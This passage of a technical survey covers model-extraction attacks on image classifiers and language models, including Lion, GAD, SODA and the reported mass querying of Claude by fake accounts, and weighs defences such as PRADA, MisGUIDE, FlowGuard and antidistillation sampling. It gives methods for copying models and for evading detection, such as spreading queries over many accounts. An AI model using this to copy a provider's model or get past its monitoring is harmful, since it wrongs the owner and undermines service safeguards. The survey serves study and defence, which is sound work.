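$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb E[R(y)]=\sum_y R(y)\,\nabla_\theta p_\theta(y)=\mathbb E\big[R(y)\,\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(y)\big].$$

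This *policy gradient* needs only the reward for each sampled text and the writer's probabilities, so no gradient has to pass through the text. It is noisy because each whole passage receives only one reward.

Measuring disagreement is also harder. Commercial language models often return only text, and two answers with different wording can both be right, so the attacker needs some kind of judge to compare them. But an answer hundreds of tokens long contains far more training signal than a class label, because every token is an example of what to write next.

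The attacker also starts from a better position. A pretrained language model can write sensible questions immediately, much as a pretrained image generator can produce images, and public collections of real users' prompts are available. The surrogate is usually pretrained as well, so much of its final score may come from that pretraining rather than from the victim.

### Lion: a game over queries

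Jiang, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Lion*, applied the search for disagreement to language models. They ruled out the gradient estimates of MAZE and DFME because those attacks need a list of class probabilities, and they expected a generator of varied, realistic instructions to be harder to train than a generator of images. Instead, they used ChatGPT as both the victim and the judge, and had it write new queries. The surrogate was LLaMA, an open model with 7 or 13 billion weights.

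The attack starts with 52,000 instructions from an earlier project and repeats these steps three times:

1. ChatGPT answers the current training instructions, and the surrogate trains on the answers.
2. Both models answer every instruction collected so far. ChatGPT scores each pair of answers from 1 to 10, twice, with the order swapped to cancel any preference for the first answer.
3. An instruction counts as hard if ChatGPT's answer beats the surrogate's by at least one point.
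4. ChatGPT writes 6,000 new instructions, half modelled on hard ones and half on easy ones. The attacker discards any that closely resemble an existing instruction. The rest become the next training set.

Steps 2 to 4 serve the same purpose as the generator in DFME, but no network learns to produce queries. ChatGPT's weights stay fixed, so it can't collapse or improve through training.

The easy instructions are meant to limit forgetting and keep the queries varied. Jiang, Chan and colleagues tested the mixture on the 7-billion-weight surrogate. The first column below shows how GPT-4 rated the surrogate's open-ended answers relative to ChatGPT's, and the others show its accuracy on two sets of reasoning questions.

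| New instructions | Open-ended answers | AGIEval | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| All hard | 89.60% | 24.3% | 30.8% |
| Two hard for each easy | 92.95% | 25.7% | 33.1% |
| Equal numbers | 93.81% | 26.3% | 32.0% |
| All easy | 90.02% | 22.1% | 24.3% |

Hard instructions helped most with reasoning, but a mixture beat hard instructions alone on every measure. Similarly, disagreement is useful in the image attacks but needs something to keep the queries diverse. Scores rose over the three rounds, with the largest gain in the first. Three rounds are too few to show the kind of swings that Nguyen and colleagues found in DisGUIDE.

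The larger surrogate scored 98.38% of ChatGPT's rating on open-ended answers, but only about 74% of its accuracy on BIG-Bench Hard (36.2% against 48.9%). It still beat Vicuna, a model of the same size trained on ChatGPT conversations, which scored 23.3%. Part of that lead probably comes from formatting, because the test counts only the first capital letter of a response. On one task with seven options, Vicuna scored 1.2%, when guessing would give about 14%.

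The attack used most of its budget to find hard queries. It made about 450,000 calls to ChatGPT, costing nearly $900, to produce 70,000 training examples. Judging every instruction twice in pools of 52,000, 58,000 and 64,000 would account for about 348,000 of those calls. MAZE has the same problem, since it uses most of its queries to train its generator.

### Generative adversarial distillation: a game over answers

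Generative adversarial distillation (GAD), the method in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Ye, Dong and colleagues, 2025), trains two networks against each other, as DFME does, but the adversarial training concerns answers rather than queries. In GAD, the "generator" is the surrogate itself. The queries are 200,000 prompts from a public collection of chatbot conversations. The victim, GPT-5-Chat, answers each one before training starts, and the attack never queries it again.

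The opponent is a discriminator $D$, which scores an answer to a prompt. The objective is

$$\max_S\;\min_D\;\mathbb E_x\Big[-\log\sigma\big(D(x,V(x))-D(x,S(x))\big)\Big],\qquad \sigma(a)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-a}},$$

where $V(x)$ and $S(x)$ are the answers of the victim and the surrogate to prompt $x$. If $D$ scores the victim's answer two points higher, the loss is about 0.13. If it can't tell the answers apart, the loss is $\log2\approx0.69$. The discriminator tries to widen the gap, and the surrogate tries to close it.

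Training begins with a warm-up. For one pass through the data, the surrogate trains on the victim's answers by ordinary fine-tuning, while the discriminator learns to separate the two models' answers. Each later step goes as follows:

1. The surrogate writes eight answers to each prompt in a batch.
2. The discriminator scores them. Subtracting the group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation shows which answers were better than usual for that prompt.
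3. A policy-gradient step makes the better answers more likely and the worse ones less likely.
4. The discriminator trains to score the victim's answer above each of the eight.

This attack is much closer to an ordinary GAN than to MAZE. The victim's stored answers take the place of the real images, so the surrogate has a fixed target. In principle, the game also has a meaningful equilibrium, where the surrogate's answers follow the same distribution as the victim's. The drawback is that the attack doesn't search for prompts on which the surrogate is wrong, so if the collection contains no questions about tax law, the attack won't add any.

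GPT-4o graded the results on a scale where 50 means they are as good as its own answers. The victim scored 51.7 on held-out prompts from the same collection.

| Surrogate | Before the attack | Fine-tuning only | GAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion weights | 45.8 | 47.5 | 48.9 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 48.7 | 49.2 | 50.8 |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 50.0 | 50.6 | 52.1 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 44.0 | 47.6 | 48.1 |
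| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 46.9 | 49.7 | 50.3 |

The adversarial stage added 0.5 to 1.6 points to what fine-tuning achieved. On three other prompt collections, fine-tuning sometimes made the surrogate worse, while GAD improved it every time. People who compared the answers also preferred GAD's.

These scores may overstate how well the method works. Ye and colleagues reported the checkpoint with the highest GPT-4o score among those with answers of acceptable length, so the figures are peaks rather than final results. GAD's answers were also longer, which would raise its scores if GPT-4o favours length. For the 7-billion-weight surrogate, they averaged 414 tokens, compared with 320 after fine-tuning and 329 for the victim.

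The paper reports no instability over a run of about 2,400 steps, a third of them warm-up. But when the discriminator was frozen, the surrogate had learned to exploit it after about 300 steps, with answers of up to 1,300 tokens that no longer resembled the victim's. A discriminator that keeps learning can correct such exploits.

The balance between the networks affects the surrogate's score here too. Without the discriminator's warm-up, the 7-billion-weight surrogate scored 49.0, slightly below fine-tuning alone. Giving the 3-billion-weight surrogate a 7-billion-weight discriminator lowered its score from 48.9 to 47.8.

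### Later work on the answer game

Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, found less steady behaviour when they reran GAD. They argue that the discriminator forgets because it trains only on the surrogate's latest answers. If the surrogate stops giving a certain kind of bad answer for a while, the discriminator may lose the ability to penalise it. To address this, they use experience replay for the discriminator, drawing half of each batch from the last 4,096 comparisons, or about 16 steps. The surrogate still learns only from its newest answers.

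Their analysis explains why old answers change the reward. For a fixed prompt, the ideal discriminator's score is, up to a constant,

$$\log\frac{p_V(y)}{q(y)},$$

where $p_V(y)$ is the victim's probability of giving answer $y$ and $q(y)$ is that answer's share of the surrogate answers used to train the discriminator. Suppose the victim gives a good kind of answer 80% of the time and a bad kind 20%, while the current surrogate does the reverse. The good kind then scores $\log16\approx2.77$ higher. If half the training answers come from a period when the surrogate gave each kind equally often, the gap falls to about 2.01. The order is unchanged, but a sudden shift in the surrogate moves the reward less.

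Replay raised scores by 1.0 to 2.0 points over GAD, averaged over four prompt collections, for two surrogates and three judging models. In one run of 748 adversarial steps, the discriminator's accuracy fell below chance six times with plain GAD and once with replay. This is weak evidence about stability because it comes from a single run and measures the discriminator, not the surrogate's quality. In the same run, GAD's discriminator picked out the victim's answer 89% of the time on average, so the surrogate was still easy to tell from its victim.

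Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SODA*, call the adversarial training fragile and remove it. Before training, the surrogate answers every prompt once. After a short fine-tuning stage, which gives a model $S_w$, training makes the victim's answer $y^+$ more likely relative to the surrogate's original answer $y^-$:

$$\mathcal L=-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{S(y^+)}{S_w(y^+)}-\beta\log\frac{S(y^-)}{S_w(y^-)}\right),$$

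where $\beta$ sets how strongly the loss holds $S$ to $S_w$. This has the same form as GAD's discriminator loss, with the surrogate's own change in log-probability in place of $D$, so no second network is needed. SODA matched or beat GAD in 15 of 16 comparisons and took about 4 hours instead of 40. Chen and colleagues copied GAD's scores from the original paper, so small differences between the methods mean little, but the saving in time is large.

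Another proposal grades the surrogate's answers against written criteria, as in *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026), instead of training a discriminator.

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) give the most useful comparison of these methods in *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?*. They ran six attacks with 1,000 queries each, using a Llama victim with 70 billion weights and a surrogate with 8 billion. They measured accuracy averaged over six question sets, similarity to the victim's answers (fidelity), and repeated sequences of four tokens (repetition).

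| Attack | Accuracy | Fidelity | Repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 61.10% | 0.337 | 0.124 |
| SODA | 61.12% | 0.338 | 0.122 |
| GAD | 55.80% | 0.148 | 0.563 |
| QEDKS, which builds its own queries | 59.10% | 0.349 | 0.119 |

GAD had the lowest accuracy of the six and its output was very repetitive, although it scored best on grade-school mathematics. The 1,000 prompts were only 1/200 of its original budget, and one pass through them would take about four steps at the original batch size, so this isn't a fair test of GAD as designed. Still, the result suggests that the adversarial game needs a lot of data before it helps, as it does with images.

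The benchmark also included LoRD, which trains the surrogate on the victim's answers and on candidate answers it generates itself. *"Yes, My LoRD." Guiding Language Model Extraction with Locality Reinforced Distillation* (Liang, Ye and colleagues, 2024) reported that LoRD needed about 87% fewer queries than ordinary training to reach its best score on one question set. In the benchmark, LoRD averaged 57.41%, below plain fine-tuning. The tests differ, so the second result doesn't refute the first, but published gains for language models seem no more likely to carry over to other tests than those for image classifiers.

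Plain fine-tuning gave the surrogate about the same accuracy with 100 queries as with 10,000. A likely reason is that the pretrained surrogate could already answer most of the questions it would ever get right. Accuracy on general tests is therefore a poor measure of what an attacker has extracted from a language model.

Some attackers choose their queries adaptively without training a generator. QEDKS expands seed questions with templates and follow-ups, which slightly improved fidelity in the benchmark but not accuracy. *MapSteal* (2026) starts with a fixed set of root questions, asks the victim for an answer and an explanation, and derives further questions from the reply until the budget runs out. It does not use the surrogate's errors to choose questions.

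### Reported copying of commercial models

The campaigns that Anthropic described in February 2026 involved about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Says Chinese AI Firms Used 16 Million Claude Queries* (2026) lists more than 13 million exchanges attributed to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. The prompts targeted skills such as coding, reasoning and tool use. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic accuses DeepSeek, other Chinese AI developers of 'industrial-scale' copying* describes the prompts as narrowly focused and highly repetitive, and reports that MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release.

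Later disclosures describe extraction on a larger scale. In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI said that billions of tokens had been taken from several American companies' models since late 2024, and that the tactics included extracting step-by-step reasoning. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) reports that Anthropic has attributed campaigns to seven laboratories. According to ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026), a second-hand summary, one operation made 151 million exchanges, and some prompts were conversations users had with the laboratories' own models.

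These tactics all rely on large volumes of prompts, either written to draw out a particular skill or taken from real users, rather than on a query generator trained against a surrogate. The use of a trained generator can't be ruled out, though, because a provider sees the prompts but not how a customer produced them. Repetition is consistent with templates, but a collapsed generator would also produce repetitive prompts. Still, a company with its own language model and users already has plenty of sensible prompts, so it has little need to train a network to invent them.

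It is also unclear how much the copying achieved. An Anthropic official told Fox News that the gains were "meaningful" and "substantial", but the company couldn't quantify them precisely (*Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts*). The three laboratories had not replied to Fox News' request for comment. Without the resulting models' training records, outsiders can't tell what came from Claude and what the laboratories developed themselves.

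### Tables, object detectors and robots

Zhao and colleagues report that attackers have rebuilt financial prediction and risk-assessment models, which typically work on tables of data, by querying them systematically. They also report that black-box access is enough to reconstruct the object detectors in self-driving systems. Both claims are only that extraction is possible. They include no measurements of how good the copies were and no evidence that an adversarial generator would help.

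Gradients should be easier to estimate for tabular victims. For a row with 20 numerical columns, one random direction gives an estimate whose cosine with the true gradient is typically $\sqrt{1/20}\approx0.22$, compared with 0.018 for a CIFAR-10 image. Perturbing each column separately would take only 21 queries. Columns that hold categories, such as a person's occupation, raise the same problem as text, because no valid input lies between "nurse" and "plumber".

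An object detector returns a list of boxes, each with a position, a label and usually a confidence score. The attacker has to match the surrogate's boxes to the victim's before measuring disagreement, and the number of boxes can change abruptly. An untrained generator might also get back mostly empty lists, which would make the cold start worse than with a classifier that always returns a class.

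Adversarial distillation has also been used to train robots. *TAD* (2026) trains a policy that turns camera images and instructions into movements, using only recordings of a teacher's behaviour and a reward learned from them. As in GAD, the adversarial objective applies to the student's behaviour rather than to queries. A robot's actions change what it sees next, so every update to the student also changes its future inputs. This would produce the distribution shift that a query generator causes in an image attack, but without a generator.

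## Defences and their effect on the game

The victim model's owner can't see the generator or the surrogate, but controls the answers that both depend on. The owner can put less information into each answer, return false answers, or refuse queries that look like part of an attack. Watermarks can also help identify a copy afterwards. All of these can affect honest customers, so a defence has to be judged by how much it harms the surrogate and how much it worsens the service.

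### Returning only the top class

The simplest defence is to return hard labels. This stops forward differences, which rely on small changes in the victim's probabilities, but not Dual Students or DisGUIDE, whose generators take their gradients from the surrogates. DisGUIDE's CIFAR-10 surrogate was only about six points less accurate with hard labels than with soft ones.

Juuti, Szyller and colleagues (2018), in *PRADA*, attacked classifiers of digits and traffic signs, starting from a few real images. Seeing the victim's probabilities rather than only its labels had almost no effect on how often the surrogate agreed with the victim, but it made adversarial examples built on the surrogate more likely to fool the victim. Returning only labels may therefore hinder these adversarial attacks more than it hinders copying the model. It also deprives honest customers of confidence scores, which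 some may need to decide which predictions a person should check.

### Distorting the probabilities

An owner can also still return soft labels but alter them first. MISLEADER, by Cheng and colleagues, compared several such defences on CIFAR-10, averaging five runs. Three of the defences could change the probabilities by up to 1.0 in total, which is enough to turn (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) into (0.4, 0.3, 0.3).

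| Defence | Surrogate, soft labels (DFME) | Surrogate, hard labels (DFMS) | Accuracy for honest users |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.36% | 84.67% | 94.91% |
| Random changes | 84.28% | 84.02% | 93.98% |
| P-poison, changes chosen to distort the surrogate's gradients | 78.06% | 84.06% | 94.58% |
| GRAD, changes chosen to redirect those gradients | 79.33% | 84.28% | 94.65% |
| MISLEADER | 40.70% | 71.04% | 95.46% |

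The first three defences barely affect the hard-label attack. *D-ADD* (2025), another defence paper, points out that changes which preserve accuracy leave the top class as it was, and a hard-label attack uses only the top class.

MISLEADER replaces the victim with the average of three networks of different designs. Before deployment, the owner trains each network $d$ in a game against a simulated surrogate $S$:

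$$\min_d\max_S\;\mathbb E_{x\sim P}\big[\mathcal L(V(x),d(x))\big]-\lambda\,\mathbb E_{x\sim\tilde P}\big[\mathcal L(S(x),d(x))\big].$$

The first term keeps $d$ close to the original victim $V$ on real images. The second rewards $d$ for being hard to copy on $\tilde P$, which consists of training images that have been cropped, recoloured or otherwise altered. The defence doesn't need to detect attacks, and it slightly improves accuracy for honest users. However, the service must run three networks for every query. The defence works much better against DFME than against the hard-label attack, which still produced a surrogate with 71% accuracy.

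### False answers to suspicious queries

Gurve, Behera and colleagues (2024), in *MisGUIDE*, give false answers only to queries that look unlike the victim's training data. Each query goes through these steps:

1. A Vision Transformer, pretrained on a large photo collection and fine-tuned on the victim's training data, turns the image into a list of 1,024 numbers, $e$.
2. The defence calculates how far $e$ is from the nearest class, $\min_c\,(e-\mu_c)^{\top}\Sigma_c^{-1}(e-\mu_c)$. Here $\mu_c$ is the average for training images of class $c$, and $\Sigma_c$ describes their spread, so a given distance counts for less in directions where the class varies a lot.
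3. If the result is above a threshold, the service returns random logits with probability 0.7. Otherwise it returns the victim's real answer.

They compared MisGUIDE with Adaptive Misinformation, an older defence that alters the answer to every suspicious query.

| CIFAR-10 accuracy | No defence | Adaptive Misinformation | MisGUIDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| DFME surrogate, soft labels | 88.4% | 14.0% | 22.5% |
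| DisGUIDE surrogate, soft labels | 94.2% | 13.4% | 24.3% |
| DisGUIDE surrogate, hard labels | 87.5% | 22.6% | 27.3% |
| Service on normal test images | 95.5% | 77.2% | 91.8% |

MisGUIDE, the older defence, harms the surrogates more, but it also lowers accuracy for honest users by 3.7 points. This nearly doubles their error rate, which is hard to accept. If random answers are right a tenth of the time, the loss implies that the detector flags roughly 6% of normal images. The detector is also an odd choice because its fine-tuned transformer scores 98.1% on CIFAR-10 when used as a classifier, which makes it more accurate than the victim model it protects.

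False answers can disrupt the training of both networks. The surrogate trains on wrong labels. A generator that estimates gradients divides the difference between two random answers by a tiny change in the query, so its estimates are huge and meaningless.

Random answers can also stop the generator from moving on to new kinds of image. No surrogate can learn to predict them, so its disagreement with the victim stays high and DFME's generator is rewarded for making more suspicious images. DisGUIDE's surrogates train on the victim's answers, though its generator doesn't use them directly, so the disagreement between surrogates may come to reflect how each has fitted the false labels. This explanation is untested, because Gurve and colleagues report the surrogates' accuracy but not the generator's behaviour.

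MisGUIDE can flag some real photographs as well as generated noise. Its detector rated a randomly chosen CIFAR-100 picture as more suspicious than a randomly chosen CIFAR-10 one about 98% of the time. In four tests of an attack that queries with existing images, the surrogates scored only 14% to 17%. Gurve and colleagues don't report a test with convincing pictures of the victim's own classes, such as those from Stable Diffusion, which would be a harder test because honest customers send similar pictures.

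### Recognising a series of queries

For each new image a client sends, PRADA finds the distance to the nearest earlier image from that client that the victim put in the same class. To save time, it compares the new image with only a selection of the earlier ones. Juuti and colleagues expected these distances to follow a roughly normal distribution for honest clients. An attack that makes new images by altering old ones by a fixed amount repeatedly produces the same few distances.

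After a client has sent 100 queries, PRADA discards extreme distances and applies the Shapiro–Wilk test, which scores how well the rest fit a normal distribution on a scale from 0 to 1. PRADA raises an alarm if the score falls below a threshold. On MNIST, with a threshold of 0.96, it detected all three attacks that Juuti and colleagues tried, two of them within 130 queries, and raised no false alarms.

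Attacks were harder to separate from honest use on traffic signs. A threshold of 0.87 gave no false alarms but missed one of the four attacks. Raising it to 0.94 caught all four but caused many false alarms for a simulated car that photographed each sign repeatedly as it approached, as an honest user might.

None of those attacks trained a generator against a surrogate. *D-ADD* describes PRADA as unsuitable for detecting DFME and DFMS. But in *FlowGuard*, Schwarzer, Loevenich and colleagues (2026) report that PRADA caught 84% of MAZE's queries and 83% of DisGUIDE's when the queries came from one account. They used only 200 attack queries. PRADA's original rule can't raise an alarm during the first 100 queries, so they must have changed the rule or counted earlier queries as caught once an alarm was raised. The two papers therefore don't settle how well PRADA works against adversarial generators.

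### Judging each query alone

FlowGuard ignores who sent a query and asks how probable the image is. It uses a *normalising flow*, a network trained on legitimate data that can gradually transform an image $x$ into noise $z_0$ and back. The log-probability of the image is

$$\log p(x)=\log p_0(z_0)-\int_0^1\operatorname{tr}\!\Big(\frac{\partial f}{\partial z}(z_t,t)\Big)\,dt,$$

where $p_0$ is a normal distribution and $f$ gives the direction and speed of the transformation at each moment $t$. The integral corrects for how much the flow stretches or squeezes the space around the image. FlowGuard blocks any query whose log-probability is below a threshold.

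Schwarzer and colleagues designed FlowGuard for intrusion detectors, which look for attacks in the network traffic of energy systems. They tested it only on CIFAR-10 images, with one run per condition. It blocked 96.5% of MAZE's queries and all of DisGUIDE's, but also 17% of legitimate ones. That would be a serious problem in practice, where most queries are presumably legitimate. If one query in 100 came from MAZE, about 95% of the queries FlowGuard blocked would be legitimate.

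Images from these generators are easy to spot because the disagreement loss doesn't reward resemblance to real data. Photographs have smooth areas, edges and recognisable objects, and a density model trained on them gives a very low probability to fine-grained patterns that lack these features. If the attacker instead uses real photographs or images from a pretrained generator, the queries have much the same structure as honest ones. A detector that relies on appearance can then distinguish them only by subject, which doesn't help if the victim is meant to classify that subject.

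*DiMEx* presents an attack that searches inside Stable Diffusion and a defence against this kind of query, called the Hybrid Stateful Ensemble. One part of the defence checks whether several small models, each trained on a portion of the data, agree with the victim about the image. The other tracks the sequence of queries. Let $h_t$ be the victim's internal representation of query $t$ just before its final layer, and $v_t=h_t-h_{t-1}$ the change from the previous query. The defence averages the cosine between successive changes over a recent window. A high average means the queries keep moving in one direction, as they might during a search.

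On CIFAR-10, the attack's success rate was 84.9% without a defence and 61.2% with PRADA. The agreement check alone reduced it to 55.4%, the sequence check alone to 41.2%, and both together to 21.6%. Honest accuracy fell by 1.4 points, and the response time rose from 12.4 to 14.2 milliseconds. These are good figures, but *DiMEx* doesn't define "success rate" and tests the defence only against its own attack.

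*DiMEx* also wrongly assumes, in its reasoning for the sequence check, that independent honest queries give an average cosine near zero. The average is about $-\tfrac12$ for independent queries of similar variety, because successive changes share the term $h_t$ with opposite signs. The gap between honest traffic and a steady search is therefore wider than the paper assumes. This doesn't help with honest queries that aren't independent, such as the pictures from an approaching car, which could also drift steadily. MAZE and DisGUIDE make each image from fresh noise, so their queries may not drift at all.

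### Limits per account

A defence that monitors each account separately has less evidence about each one when an attack is spread across many accounts. When Schwarzer and colleagues divided their 200 attack queries among 100 accounts, PRADA's detection rate fell to zero, while FlowGuard's didn't change. PRADA was bound to miss the attack, because two queries per account are too few for any test of a distribution. A full DisGUIDE attack of 8 million queries, divided among the same number of accounts, would give PRADA 80,000 queries per account, which is plenty to analyse.

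Even so, a fixed limit per account is weak protection. The campaigns that Anthropic reported in February 2026 averaged about 670 exchanges per account, and a busy legitimate customer could easily make that many. A limit low enough to stop such a campaign would also block legitimate users.

*Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (Diao, Gai and colleagues, 2026) makes additional accounts less useful instead of trying to find them. It makes the random numbers that a language or image generator uses to vary its answers depend on the topic of the query and on how many times the account has asked about that topic. Two accounts that ask similar questions at the same count share random numbers, so their answers tend to be similar. A customer with one account still gets independent answers with the usual probabilities.

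In the simplest version, which ignores the query, $K$ accounts that each make $T$ requests receive only $T$ different answers in total. The theoretical bound on the surrogate's error from limited data then shrinks as $1/\sqrt T$ instead of $1/\sqrt{KT}$. With 50 accounts, the bound is about seven times as large.

The defence had a smaller measured effect on language models. A Llama model answered 43.6% of grade-school mathematics questions correctly before copying, 73.4% after copying without the defence and 62.7% after copying with it. Across five such tests, the surrogates kept between 56% and 81% of their usual gain, so copying was still worthwhile. Diao and colleagues expect less protection when the queries cover many topics. The defence would mainly harm honest groups that use several accounts, such as researchers running a large evaluation, because they would get less varied answers.

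### Text that teaches less

Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025), in *Antidistillation Sampling*, change the answers themselves. A language model's written reasoning is valuable training data, so they favour words that are plausible but bad for a student to learn from. The owner keeps a small stand-in student with weights $\theta$ and calculates $g$, the direction in which changing those weights most increases its errors on a chosen task. For each possible next token, the method computes

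$$\widehat\Delta=\frac{\log p(\text{token};\,\theta+\epsilon g)-\log p(\text{token};\,\theta)}{\epsilon}.$$

A positive value means that the worsened student is more likely to write this token, so training on it would push a student in the harmful direction. The model adds $\lambda\widehat\Delta$ to the token's usual log-probability before drawing the next token. Here the defender uses the forward difference from DFME. Two runs of the stand-in give a value for every token, whereas the exact calculation would need a separate gradient for each.

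On mathematics questions, the protected model could keep about 70% accuracy while students trained on its reasoning became less accurate than they were before training. Making the protected model's choices more random had the same effect only when its own accuracy fell to 20%. The student and the stand-in had different designs, so the defence doesn't require knowing which model the copier uses.

These defences can make a model's reasoning harder for honest users to read. Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation*, found protected reasoning that switched languages or contained meaningless fragments even when the final answer was right. The defences also add computing time, because the stand-in has to run for every token. The protection may not last, since Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Defenses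 Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, found that mild versions lost their effect once the student had further training.

### Watermarks that survive copying

A watermark can help an owner prove that a model was copied, but it doesn't prevent the copying. The owner trains the victim to give an unexpected label to certain secret images, then tests whether a suspect model does the same. Surrogates often lose the watermark because the attack's queries don't resemble the secret images.

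*DeepTracer* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) builds its secret images from the victim's own subject matter. Each combines shrunken pictures from four classes and is labelled with the class that an ordinary model would rate least likely. An additional loss pulls the victim's outputs for these images towards its outputs for normal members of that class, so a surrogate that learns the main task should also learn the watermark. Yang and colleagues keep only the images that receive their secret label from a trial copy but not from an unmarked model, and call a suspect stolen if it gives the secret label to more than 20% of them.

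The watermark changed the victims' accuracy by less than one point on three datasets. On Fashion-MNIST, DFME surrogates with 68% to 70% accuracy gave the secret label every time. On CIFAR-10, they gave it 97% to 100% of the time, but they were only 17% to 26% accurate. Copies that inaccurate are not useful, and they might give the secret label to most images of any kind. A surrogate trained on real photographs provides better evidence on CIFAR-10, because it was 75.9% accurate and gave the secret label 98.75% of the time. The watermark still needs to be tested on accurate data-free copies, such as DisGUIDE's.

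### What remains unproven

Nobody has shown that any of these defences can stop an attacker who knows about it and adapts. Schwarzer and colleagues and Cheng and colleagues both leave such attackers to future work. How much the defences harm honest users is also uncertain, because most of the tests use benchmark images instead of real customers' queries. Tests of the image defences measure the finished surrogate or the queries caught, but not the surrogate's accuracy during the attack, so it is unknown whether false answers make the game oscillate more or settle on a worse copy.
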